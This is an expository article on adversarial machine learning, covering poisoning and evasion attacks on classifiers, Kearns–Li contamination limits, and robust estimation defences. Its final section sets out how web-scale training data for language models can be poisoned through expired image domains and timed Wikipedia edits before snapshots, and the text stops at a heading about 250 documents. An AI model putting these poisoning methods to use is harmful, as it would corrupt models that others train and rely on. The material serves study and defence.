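# Why machine learning fails when its data responds to it: risk factors, attacker knowledge and how the risk is assessed

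## What does a standard learner assume about its data?

Machine learning is a way of building a program from examples. A spam filter could use handwritten rules, such as blocking any message that mentions cheap watches, but senders change their wording, so the rules need constant repair. A learning algorithm instead takes many old messages, each labelled as spam or legitimate, and produces a rule for labelling new ones. That rule is a *classifier*, a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as the words of an email, and returns a predicted label. The labelled messages are the *training data*. Spam filters, virus scanners and intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for break-ins, all came to use classifiers, and much of the early research on hostile data studied one of these systems.

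To choose among possible classifiers the algorithm needs a price for mistakes. A *loss function* $\ell(y, f(x))$ supplies one: it is zero when the prediction matches the true label $y$ and positive otherwise. The simplest version charges 1 for every wrong label. *Empirical risk minimization* then picks, from a family $F$ of candidates, the classifier with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

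$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda\,\rho(f)$$

Many versions add a last term, a penalty $\rho(f)$ on complicated classifiers, with a weight $\lambda$ that the designer sets. Without some limit on complexity, the classifier that best fits the training data may be useless on new data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the extreme case of a lookup table that returns the right label for every training message but cannot classify a new one.

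The formula minimizes the average loss on old messages, $\hat R(f)$, but the owner of the inbox cares about the expected loss on new ones, $R(f)$. To connect the two, a standard learner assumes that every message, old or new, is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution. Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed".

Under that assumption the argument runs as follows. For one classifier fixed in advance, the $n$ training losses are independent copies of a single random quantity with mean $R(f)$, so their average settles near $R(f)$ as $n$ grows. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the chance of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But the algorithm does not fix its classifier in advance. It picks the one with the best score, and the best score out of many is partly luck.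 Adding up the chance of failure over all $|F|$ candidates takes care of this: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$|\hat R(f) - R(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|F|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 training messages and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.03. A filter that errs on 1% of its training mail will then, with 95% confidence, err on at most about 4% of new mail. This bound depends on both parts of the assumption. Independence keeps the average error on the training mail close to its expected value, and the identical distribution makes that expected value the error rate on new mail. If the later mail comes from a different distribution, the inequality still holds for the training distribution, but it no longer bounds the error rate on the mail the filter receives.

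Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, call this premise of a shared, unchanging source the *stationarity assumption*. If the training data come from a *training distribution* $P_T$ and the data the model later faces come from an *evaluation distribution* $P_E$, the assumption is that $P_T = P_E$. They point out that the usual checks on a model rest on the same assumption. Cross-validation, for example, splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. This exposes a lookup table, because the model is tested on messages it wasn't trained on. But those messages also come from $P_T$, so the test can't show whether $P_E$ is different. Splitting the old mail in other ways doesn't help, and a filter can score 99% in cross-validation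 and fail the week after.

Learning theory is built on the same assumption. In the 1980s Leslie Valiant proposed the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) model, which requires an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a classifier with error below a chosen $\varepsilon$, whatever the distribution of the data. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), explain that this requirement is milder than it seems because the model measures error under the same distributions that supplied the training examples, so a learner can ignore inputs that almost never appear. If one email in 100,000 is of some odd type, a filter that misclassifies every email of that type barely increases its overall error. Ignoring the odd type is reasonable as long as nobody can make it common.

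### Drift, self-interest and attack

Data sources change for many reasons unrelated to the model. Slang changes, a shop's customers grow older, or a company buys new network equipment. This is called *drift*, and the usual remedy is retraining. An *online learner*, which updates itself continuously on incoming data, can follow slow drift without manual retraining.

Other changes happen because of the model. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) mentions webmasters who rework their pages and links to climb in search rankings, and merchants who keep altering their websites so that price-comparison programs cannot read them. Such a webmaster wants visitors and may run an honest business. He need not care whether the search engine works well for anyone else, but its ranking function has shaped his pages. The paper lists such people alongside terrorists and fraudsters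 as adversaries, which is fair mathematically but blurs the difference between pursuing one's own interest and wanting the system to err.

In a deliberate attack, someone changes the data in order to cause errors. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, gives the example of image spam. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. The spammers defeated both by adding random visual noise, so the designers turned to classifiers that used the images' visual properties. Image spam declined afterwards, but Biggio and Roli are unsure whether the filters were responsible, since sending images also required more time and bandwidth.

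Drift differs from the other two cases in that $P_E$ does not depend on $f$. Dalvi and colleagues note that methods for tracking drift allow the source to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier. When the change does depend on the classifier, retraining on last month's mail produces a new classifier, which changes the distribution again. Retraining may even make things worse. An online learner changes its predictions in response to the data it receives, and Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that this could let an adversary shape the changes, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice.

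### Why an attack is worse than drift of the same size

Suppose a filter gets 2% of messages wrong, and then 10% of the mail changes. If the cause is a shift in fashion, the filter might get 20% of the new messages wrong, ten times its usual rate. The overall error would then be $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$. If a spammer instead supplies that same 10%, and sends only messages he knows the filter will get wrong, the overall error is $0.9 \times 2\% + 10\% = 11.8\%$.

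There is a general form of this. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$R_E(f) - R_T(f) \le d(P_T, P_E)$$

where $R_T$ and $R_E$ are the expected losses under the two distributions, and $d$ is their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of cases. So $d$ is a natural measure of how far the source has moved, and it caps the damage. Drift would have to land on the classifier's mistakes by accident to come anywhere near the cap. The spammer in the example gets within a fraction of a percentage point of it, because the mistakes are what he is aiming at.

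In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe the attacker's task as constructing an evaluation distribution that gives high probability to the inputs where the learner's mistakes harm the defender most. They describe what an attacker would do if he could, and do not measure how close real attackers come. A real attacker first has to find those inputs, and then has to give something up to use them. In an example from Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer will stop disguising his emails before they no longer sell the product.

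Training data show the same asymmetry. In the mildest model of bad data, every label flips independently with the same probability, below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes this noise as "benign" because it treats all examples alike. Efficient algorithms can tolerate a lot of it, since the wrong labels don't depend on the learner and largely average out. Kearns and Li studied the opposite extreme, an adversary who has unlimited computing power, knows the right answer, the distributions and the algorithm's internal state, and can replace a share of the examples with anything. They proved that a learner can tolerate only a small share of such examples when high accuracy is required.

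An adversary can violate the assumption of independent draws without using false labels, by choosing which correctly labeled examples to include. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) considers an adversary who can only add such examples, and proves that they can hurt the learner, even though one would expect more correct data to help.

### The attack–defence game

Barreno and colleagues turned all this into a game between a defender, who chooses how to learn, and an attacker, who chooses data. It comes in two versions. In what they call the *exploratory* game the attacker can reach only the data that arrive after training:

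1. The defender chooses a learning procedure $H$, for example empirical risk minimization with a particular loss and penalty.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ for producing an evaluation distribution.
3. A training set $X$ comes from a distribution $P_T$ that the attacker has not touched.
4. Training produces the classifier $f = H(X)$.
5. The attacker's procedure takes $X$ and $f$, or as much of them as he can find out, and returns $P_E = A_E(X, f)$.
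6. An evaluation set $E$ comes from $P_E$, and the defender pays the total cost $\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x, f(x), y)$.

Here $C$ is the real cost of giving the label $f(x)$ to an input whose true label is $y$; the loss function used in training is only a tractable substitute for it. For simplicity, the game assumes that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Stationarity fails at the fifth step, which in the textbook setting would be $P_E = P_T$, because in the game $P_E$ depends on the finished classifier. The attacker doesn't need inside information to adapt to the classifier, since $A_E$ may include *probing*, which means sending test messages and watching which ones get through.

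At the second step of the *causative* game, the attacker also picks a procedure $A_T$, which determines the training distribution. Depending on the setting, he may fully control some fraction of the examples (the *contamination share*) or only slightly influence how the data are generated. The rest of the game proceeds as before, but $f$ now depends partly on his choices, so he can arrange for it to make mistakes where they benefit him.

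An attack that James Newsome and colleagues published in 2006 uses both of the attacker's choices. Its target was Polygraph, a program that looked for features shared by captured samples in order to recognize viruses that keep changing their form. The attacker puts an irrelevant feature, or red herring, into every malicious sample that the program will train on, so the program learns to treat it as a necessary mark of the virus. The attacker then leaves the feature out of the real attack, and the program fails to detect the virus. In the terms of the game, the red herring is in $P_T$ but not in $P_E$.

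Real contests seldom end after one round. Barreno and colleagues also let the game repeat, with both players remembering earlier rounds and trying to keep their accumulated cost low. This is closer to how a spam filter that retrains every week operates.

### Three axes for classifying attacks

The same group sorts attacks along three axes, and illustrates them with a filter that judges email by its words.

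*Influence* distinguishes causative attacks, which affect the learner's training, from exploratory attacks, which do not. For example, a spammer planning a causative attack might want to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first mails the harmless sentence "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that registers only which words occur cannot tell the two messages apart, so if it trains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it will later let the pitch through. The plan fails if the filter does not retrain in time, or if the pitch contains a word such as "Viagra" that is too strongly associated with spam.

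*Security violation* refers to the kind of error the attacker wants to cause. In an *integrity* attack, the attacker seeks false negatives, so that the classifier lets hostile inputs in, while in an *availability* attack, the attacker seeks false positives, so that the system shuts out its own users. To attack availability, the attacker sends spam padded with words common in ordinary mail. Once the filter has trained on it, it treats those words as signs of spam and starts to block the victim's real mail. The 2006 version of the scheme instead defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, of either kind, that the system becomes unusable.

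*Specificity* ranges continuously from *targeted* to *indiscriminate*. A spammer who needs to deliver one particular advertisement, and misspells its telltale words until it gets through, is at the targeted end. If he has a dozen campaigns and is content for any of them to succeed, he is at the indiscriminate end and has an easier job.

Since the axes are independent, there are eight classes of attack, though some have few members. The group's spam example of an exploratory availability attack is to forge the victim's address as the sender of a huge mailing, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This attack barely involves the classifier. The group suspects that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training data will usually find a better way than using the learner.

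Causative attacks are now called *poisoning attacks*, and exploratory attacks on integrity are called *evasion attacks*. Biggio and Roli also include a third kind of violation, loss of privacy, in which an attacker extracts information about the system, its users or its data.

### Where the question came from

The oldest of these works, by Kearns and Li, extends a model that Valiant introduced in 1985. Its malicious errors stood for errors caused by careless teachers, bad transmission lines and faulty hardware, not by criminals. Kearns and Li chose a malicious adversary because they saw no good reason to assume that real errors would be well behaved.

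In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues introduced an adversary with motives and a budget, modelling spam filtering as a game in which both sides weigh costs. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* presented the first version of the three axes in 2006 and proposed a set of defences, which it described as speculative. Many later papers date the field from 2014, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool neural networks for image recognition. Biggio and Roli dispute this date and say the field began ten years earlier, with the work on spam.

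In *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments* (2011), Blaine Nelson, Battista Biggio and Pavel Laskov criticize traditional methods for allowing only for benign errors in the data. They include adversarial corruption in the learning problem itself and derive from it a criterion for how robust a classifier is to contaminated training data.

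## How far can a small share of chosen training data move a learner?

If a list of 100 zeros gains one more number, 1,000, its mean rises from 0 to 1,000/101, or about 9.9, and a larger number would raise it further. The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, stays at 0. It would still be 0 with 99 copies of 1,000 in the list, but with 101 copies it would be 1,000.

The mean and the median both come from empirical risk minimization, with the learner choosing a single number instead of a classifier. The mean minimizes the average squared distance to the data, and the median minimizes the average absolute distance. Squaring makes a distant point count for much more, so the choice of loss function largely determines how much damage one bad example can do.

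Statisticians have studied contaminated data since the 1960s and have two standard measures of its effect. The *influence function* describes what a very small amount of contamination does when all of it sits at one place $z$. Let $T(P)$ be the estimate that a method $T$ would reach with unlimited data from a distribution $P$, let $\delta_z$ be the distribution that always returns $z$, and let $\alpha$ be the contamination share. Then

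$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=\lim_{\alpha\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\alpha)P+\alpha\,\delta_z\big)-T(P)}{\alpha}$$

The influence function of the mean is $z-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $P$, so it grows without limit as $z$ moves away from $\mu$. For the median of a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the influence function never exceeds about 1.25 however far away $z$ is, so 1% contamination moves the median by roughly 0.0125. A method is robust in this sense if its influence function is bounded.

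The *breakdown point* measures resistance to larger amounts of altered data. It is the largest fraction of the data that an attacker can replace with arbitrary values without being able to push the estimate towards infinity. Davies and Gather credit Frank Hampel with introducing the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber with the simple version for finite samples in the early 1980s. The mean has a breakdown point of 0 and the median has one just under one half.

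*Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) proves that replacing half the points can move an estimate arbitrarily far if the estimate shifts with the data, so that adding 5 to every point adds 5 to the estimate. Suppose such an estimate always stayed near its original value when half the points were replaced. Take a sample and a copy of it shifted very far away, and build a new data set from half of each. The new data set can be made from either one by replacing half its points, so its estimate would have to be near both the sample's estimate and the copy's. This is impossible because those two estimates are also very far apart.

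### A limit for every learner

A similar argument with two indistinguishable situations gives a limit for classifiers. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below $e$ once the contamination share reaches

$$\alpha = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

The share is 9.1% for an error of 10%, and 0.99% for an error of 1%. The result requires only that the family of classifiers contain two that overlap in the way the proof needs, which is a weak condition.

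The proof can be told with four kinds of email. Messages about pills are always spam and office mail is always legitimate. In world A, messages about watches are spam and messages about loans are legitimate, while in world B it is the other way round. The learner receives one stream of spam and one of legitimate mail, and in each stream the disputed kind makes up 10% of the genuine messages. The attacker replaces one message in eleven, which is $0.10/1.10$. For every 110 messages in the spam stream, the learner gets on average:

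| Subject | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Pills | 90 genuine | 90 genuine |
| Watches | 10 genuine | 10 planted |
| Loans | 10 planted | 10 genuine |

The totals are the same in both worlds. The attacker does the reverse in the legitimate stream, where the learner gets 90 office messages, 10 about watches and 10 about loans in either world. A filter that labels both disputed subjects correctly in one world gets both wrong in the other, and a mistake on either subject misclassifies 10% of a class, so the error is not below 10%. The learner can therefore only guess. An attacker with a larger share can get the same result by leaving some of his messages honest.

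More data does not help, because the two worlds produce identical streams at any length. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, the number needed is at least of the order of $e/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the distance from the limit and $d$ measures how rich the family of classifiers is. For $e = 0.10$, raising contamination from 8% to 9% divides $\Delta$ by 12, which multiplies the first term by 144.

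The theorem assumes the worst about nearly everything. Its attacker knows the truth and the learner's internal state, as the previous section described. In its distribution of mail, the disputed subjects make up exactly the share that the learner may get wrong, and the learner has no prior reason to favour either world. Kearns and Li wanted a guarantee for every distribution, so even one this contrived counts. A real filter with 9% bad data might do much better than 10% error. It might also do much worse, because the theorem is about the best possible learner.

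A share $\alpha$ of bad data forces an error of about $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is only slightly more than 1% when 1% of the data is bad. Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can get close to this. If $\alpha$ is below $e/4$ and the sample is large enough, any classifier that nearly minimizes the number of mistakes on the training data has an error below $e$. But finding such a classifier may require trying every candidate, which is infeasible for most families of classifiers. Practical learners therefore minimize a smoother loss, and many such losses give extra weight to distant points, as squared distance does for the mean. Much of an attacker's influence comes from the use of these losses in place of counting mistakes.

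The share of attacker-chosen examples a learner can tolerate also depends on which examples it sees. Suppose it receives only positive examples, as a detector trained only on captured attacks would, and has to learn a rule of the form "contains all of these words and none of those" from a vocabulary of $n$ words. Kearns and Li prove that the tolerable share is then below $e/(n-1)$, where $e$ is the target error. With 1,001 words and a target error of 10%, that is one example in 10,000. There are $n$ rival rules, each of which excludes a different rare kind of message. To hide which rule is correct, the attacker only has to supply the kind it excludes. That kind can be very rare, so he needs very few examples.

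So far, chance has decided which examples the attacker may replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* compares this attacker with a "nasty" one, who sees the whole data set before choosing which examples to replace. The best error that a fixed rule can guarantee rises from $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to $2\alpha$ against the nasty attacker, or from 5.3% to 10% when 5% of the data is contaminated. The error is higher because he can remove evidence as well as plant it. If two rules disagree about 10% of the mail, he can flip the labels on half of those messages, and the learner cannot tell which half is genuine.

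For learners with realistic computing time, the comparison depends on whether they know the distribution of inputs in advance. If they must cope with any distribution, the paper proves that the nasty attacker is essentially no harder to deal with, apart from that higher error. If they know the distribution, there are problems on which an efficient algorithm tolerates some share of chosen data from the first attacker, but no efficient algorithm tolerates even a thousandth of that share from the nasty one. The proof works for any ratio, under a standard assumption from cryptography. These problems are artificial, built from codes and pseudorandom functions, so they are weak evidence about spam filters.

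### What counts as robust for a classifier?

Kearns and Li's limit applies to all learners, so it cannot be used to compare them. Influence functions can compare estimators, but *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments* argues that they mislead for classifiers. A single point can have unlimited influence on the mean only because it may lie arbitrarily far away. Classifier inputs often have a fixed range. For example, a pixel is between 0 and 255, and a word is either in a message or not. If the input space is bounded, every classifier counts as robust, so the criterion cannot distinguish between classifiers.

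Limiting the values that training examples can take may do little to protect a learner. Suppose a filter measures the fraction of suspicious words in a message, from 0 to 1, and assigns the message to the class with the nearer average. Legitimate mail averages 0.2 and spam 0.3. An attacker who controls 20% of the examples labelled legitimate sets them all to 1, the highest value allowed. This raises the legitimate average to $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.36$. An ordinary message at 0.2 is now closer to the spam average, so the filter blocks it.

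The breakdown point has the same defect. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* notes that a statistic with values in a bounded, closed set trivially has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible score. The direction of a linear classifier's boundary is such a statistic because it can turn by at most 180 degrees, but a turn that large reverses every label the classifier assigns.

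Nelson, Biggio and Laskov therefore measure the loss itself. Let $f^*$ be the best classifier of any kind, $f_F$ the best one in the family $F$ that the learner searches, $f_n$ the one it finds from $n$ clean examples, and $\hat f_n$ the one it finds after contamination. With $R$ as the expected loss on clean data, the excess over the best possible classifier splits into three parts:

$$R(\hat f_n)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f_n)-R(f_n)}_{\text{robustness}}$$

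The gap between a trained learner's error and the lowest achievable error, averaged over random training sets, is the sum of the approximation error, the estimation error and the robustness error. Suppose the best conceivable filter gets 1% of mail wrong, the best linear filter 3%, a linear filter trained on clean mail 4%, and the same filter trained on contaminated mail 9%. The approximation error is then 2 percentage points, the estimation error 1 and the robustness error 5. A richer family of filters lowers the approximation error and more data lowers the estimation error, but neither is designed to reduce the robustness error. If the attacker's share stays constant as the data set grows, the robustness error may not shrink.

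Computing the robustness error directly would require the true labels, so Nelson, Biggio and Laskov bound it. With a loss of 1 per mistake, the two classifiers can only differ in loss on inputs where they give different labels, and there by at most 1 each. Hence

$$R(\hat f_n)-R(f_n)\le \Pr\big[\hat f_n(x)\ne f_n(x)\big]$$

The right-hand side requires only unlabeled inputs. It may be too pessimistic, because contamination can also correct a mistake by accident. A learning algorithm's score is its worst case over everything the attacker can do to the data.

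For one family of classifiers the disagreement has a simple geometric form. A hyperplane through the origin splits the inputs into two halves, and its classifier is $f(x)=\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x)$, where the vector $w$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the clean vector $w$ and the contaminated vector $\hat w$. If every direction of $x$ is equally likely, then

$$\Pr\big[\hat f_n(x)\ne f_n(x)\big]=\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

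In two dimensions, the classifiers' boundaries are two lines that cross at the centre of a circle at an angle $\theta$. The classifiers disagree in two opposite wedges, each of angle $\theta$, which together make up $2\theta/2\pi = \theta/\pi$ of the circle. In more dimensions, only the projection of $x$ onto the plane of $w$ and $\hat w$ matters, so the fraction is the same. A rotation of 30 degrees, or $\pi/6$, gives a disagreement of 1/6, and the attack can add at most about 17 percentage points to the error. At 90 degrees, the classifiers agree only half the time.

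The assumption that all directions are equally likely is questionable, and without it the angle between two boundaries is a poor measure of damage unless we also know where the data lie. For example, the data might follow a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the origin, with the clean boundary along the horizontal axis. If the cloud of data is round, rotating the boundary by 30 degrees changes 17% of the labels. The same rotation changes 45% if the cloud is stretched tenfold along the clean boundary, but only 2% if it is stretched tenfold across it.

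An attacker who also controls later inputs can do more damage. Rotating the decision boundary by one degree changes only 0.6% of labels under the uniform distribution, but if the attacker can find the narrow wedge where they changed, he can choose all his inputs from it. Using the uniform distribution makes the measure depend on the learner alone. This is reasonable for ranking algorithms, but it gives no estimate of the loss in a particular deployment.

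### What the attacker may change

The worst case depends on what the attacker can do, and Nelson, Biggio and Laskov list four kinds of contamination. In the most familiar, the insertion of outliers, the attacker controls a limited share of the examples and can set them to anything. The breakdown point and Kearns and Li's theorem both assume this power. In a later paper, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, the same three researchers used this power against a popular type of classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They repeatedly calculated which direction to move a training point to raise the classifier's error, then moved it a little that way.

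A second attacker can alter all of the data, but each example only slightly. If no point moves by more than $r$, the mean and the median can each move by up to $r$, so the median no longer has an advantage, and there are no outliers to look for. A better defence is to restrict the classifier's weights. Moving $x$ by $r$ changes the score $w\cdot x$ by at most $r\lVert w\rVert$, so a penalty on large weights, which many learners include anyway, limits the harm.

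In label flipping, an attacker changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs. For example, someone can press the "report spam" button on other people's mail but cannot write that mail. The inputs remain natural, so checking them alone won't reveal anything odd. Random flips largely average out, but chosen flips don't, and the argument for the limit of $2\alpha$ relied only on chosen flips.

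In the fourth case, the attacker can alter only a fixed set of features, but can change those in any way. A spammer writes the text of a message but has less control over the route it takes or the age of the account that sent it. The learner could ignore the features the attacker controls, but this would increase its approximation error, possibly a great deal, because the text of an email is also the best evidence of whether it is spam.

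### Robust estimation in many dimensions

The obvious defence against inserted outliers is to delete them before training, but this can fail if the defender uses the poisoned data to estimate what is normal, because the poisoned points may distort that estimate. *Certified defenses for data poisoning attacks* reports an experiment on telling handwritten 1s from 7s in which an attacker with 30% poisoned data subverted outlier removal in this way and raised the test error to 40%. The paper's upper bound for a defence that did not depend on the poisoned data was 7%.

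High dimension makes it harder to spot an attacker's points by their distance from the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain why in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, using a round bell curve in $d$ dimensions. Its points typically lie about $\sqrt d$ from the mean, because small deviations in many features add up. With 10,000 features and a standard deviation of 1 in each, that distance is 100. If an attacker puts 1% of the points at distance 100, all in the same direction, the mean moves by 1, or one standard deviation, even though those points are no farther out than ordinary ones.

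The median does not extend well to data with many features. Taking the median of each feature separately, or choosing the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can leave an error on the order of $\alpha\sqrt d$, which is again about 1 in this example. Tukey's median, a point chosen to be a good median along every direction at once, reduces the error to the order of $\alpha$, or 0.01. But computing it is NP-hard in general, so no fast algorithm is known and probably none exists.

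In 2016 two groups found a way out, one of them including both Diakonikolas and Kane. Their starting point was that a defender need not find every outlier. Bad points scattered in random directions mostly cancel out, so only those that pull together can do harm, and by pulling together they increase the variance in their direction. If a share $\alpha$ of the points moves the mean by $s$, those points are on average $s/\alpha$ away, and they add at least $\alpha(s/\alpha)^2=s^2/\alpha$ to the variance. In the example that is $1/0.01=100$, in a direction where clean data would have a variance of 1. The *filtering* algorithm makes use of this:

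1. Compute the mean of the data and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would show, return the mean.
3. Otherwise remove, or give less weight to, points that lie unusually far out in that direction, and start again.

Each round also removes some good points, but the guarantee holds as long as it removes more bad weight than good. If the clean data have thin tails and a variance of 1 in every direction, the final error is of the order of $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$, about 0.02 for 1% contamination. If the variance is only known to be at most $\sigma^2$, the error is of the order of $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$, or $0.1\sigma$ for the same contamination. Both errors match the theoretical limits up to constant factors, and neither depends on the number of features. Early versions needed too much data and time for large problems. In *Being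 Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues reduced both requirements and reported state-of-the-art performance on synthetic and real data.

### What the protection costs

If an attacker can set his data points exactly, some error remains however much data the learner has. Two bell curves whose means differ by an amount on the order of his share $\alpha$ overlap so much that he can fill in the difference and make the two contaminated sources identical, as in the story of the watches and the loans. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) considers a weaker attacker, who chooses only the centre of each bad point before the same random noise blurs it as blurs the good ones. If his share is below a certain constant, the learner can find the true mean to any accuracy, given enough data.

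The defender also has to assume something about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example where robust estimation is otherwise impossible. In it, exactly one value has positive probability, $\alpha$, and that value is also the mean. Without an attacker, the learner can find the mean by waiting until some value appears twice. An attacker can prevent this by replacing every copy of that value, which removes all trace of the mean from the data. Limits on the variance or the tails rule out such cases, but whether real data satisfy those limits has to be checked empirically.

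Ignoring constants and logarithms, the thin-tailed guarantee needs about $d/\alpha^2$ examples, which is 100 million for 10,000 features and 1% contamination. The weaker guarantee needs about $d/\alpha$, or one million. If only $k$ of the features matter, far fewer examples can be enough. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs somewhat more than $k^4\log d/\alpha$ examples. Its running time grows roughly with the square of $d$, and its error is of the order of $k^{1/(2L)}\sqrt\alpha$. The user can choose a larger $L$ to shrink the factor in $k$, but the algorithm then takes longer to run.

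Computing time is no longer the main obstacle to estimating a mean from contaminated data. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) cites a method whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data set, provided that the user knows an upper bound on the variance. Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to a numerical target, is harder. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) reports that, for bell-shaped inputs, about $d/\alpha^2$ examples are enough for the best possible error, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is the contaminated share of the data. However, the known method for doing this takes exponential time. A 2019 algorithm runs in polynomial time and comes within a logarithmic factor of that error, but uses about $d^2/\alpha^2$ examples. With 1,000 features and 1%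 contamination, the first method needs about ten million examples and the second about ten billion.

Researchers have done less on classifiers, the target of most attacks in this field. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) adapts filtering to them. An existing method approximates the unknown classifier by fitting a polynomial in the features to the data. It works well against flipped labels but fails against altered inputs, because a polynomial can take an enormous value at a distant point, and a single such point can spoil the fit. The new method therefore removes inputs on which some polynomial is much larger than it should be under the assumed distribution before it does the fitting. The resulting error is at most $2\alpha$ plus a small term, which is the best that a fixed rule can guarantee against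 a nasty attacker.

For a fixed accuracy, the running times match the best known for data in which only labels are flipped, so for these families the attacker gains little by also altering inputs. The times are often large, growing roughly as $2^{\sqrt d}$ for *monotone* classifiers, where adding a feature can never turn a positive label into a negative one. The learner must also know the distribution of the clean inputs. Klivans and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since there is strong evidence that even linear classifiers are computationally hard to learn from noisy data without this knowledge.

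They also consider an attacker who adds more examples than the clean data contain. If the attacker doubles the size of the data set, and the best classifier in the family gets 5% of the whole mixture wrong, their method guarantees an error of about 10% on clean data for many families. The error can double because all of the mistakes might fall on the clean half of the data, and the learner can't identify that half. No method can guarantee less than 5% here. For monotone classifiers, any learner facing an attacker this strong needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

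## Does more clean data protect a large language model?

The limits in the previous section depend on the attacker's share of the data, which suggests that adding enough clean data to make that share negligible would protect a model. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, seem to get this protection automatically. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. *Fine-tuning* on a much smaller set of examples then turns the model into an assistant. Larger models need more pretraining text, so a fixed number of planted documents makes up a smaller share of it.

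In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, for example 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, might learn from 260 billion tokens. The attacker would then have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, considers such volumes unrealistic. Large models would therefore be fairly safe if an attack's success depended on the percentage of text the attacker controlled.

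### How strangers contribute training data

Anyone can publish a web page, and a crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, may pick it up for a training dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker can make sure their content is included.

The first attack exploited large collections of captioned images. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, their maintainers published only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images later. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it can put any picture at the old address, and users would download that picture on the assumption that it was the one the maintainer had seen. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list several hundred million images, for $60.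 COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and some of its domains had expired by the time it was released, so it was vulnerable from the first day.

The researchers bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model give a chosen image a chosen wrong label.

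The second way to corrupt training data was through Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made twice a month by going through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles were vulnerable to this, though they expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

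The researchers looked for signs of the expired-domain attack in two image collections and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six collections published cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that change if a file changes at all, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check can discard much of a collection. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. Requiring a match discards the other 1.8 million, many of which may only have been resized. A hash also shows only that a file has not changed since the maintainer saw it, so it can't detect a page that was malicious from the start, which is the usual concern with web text.

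### The same 250 documents in every model

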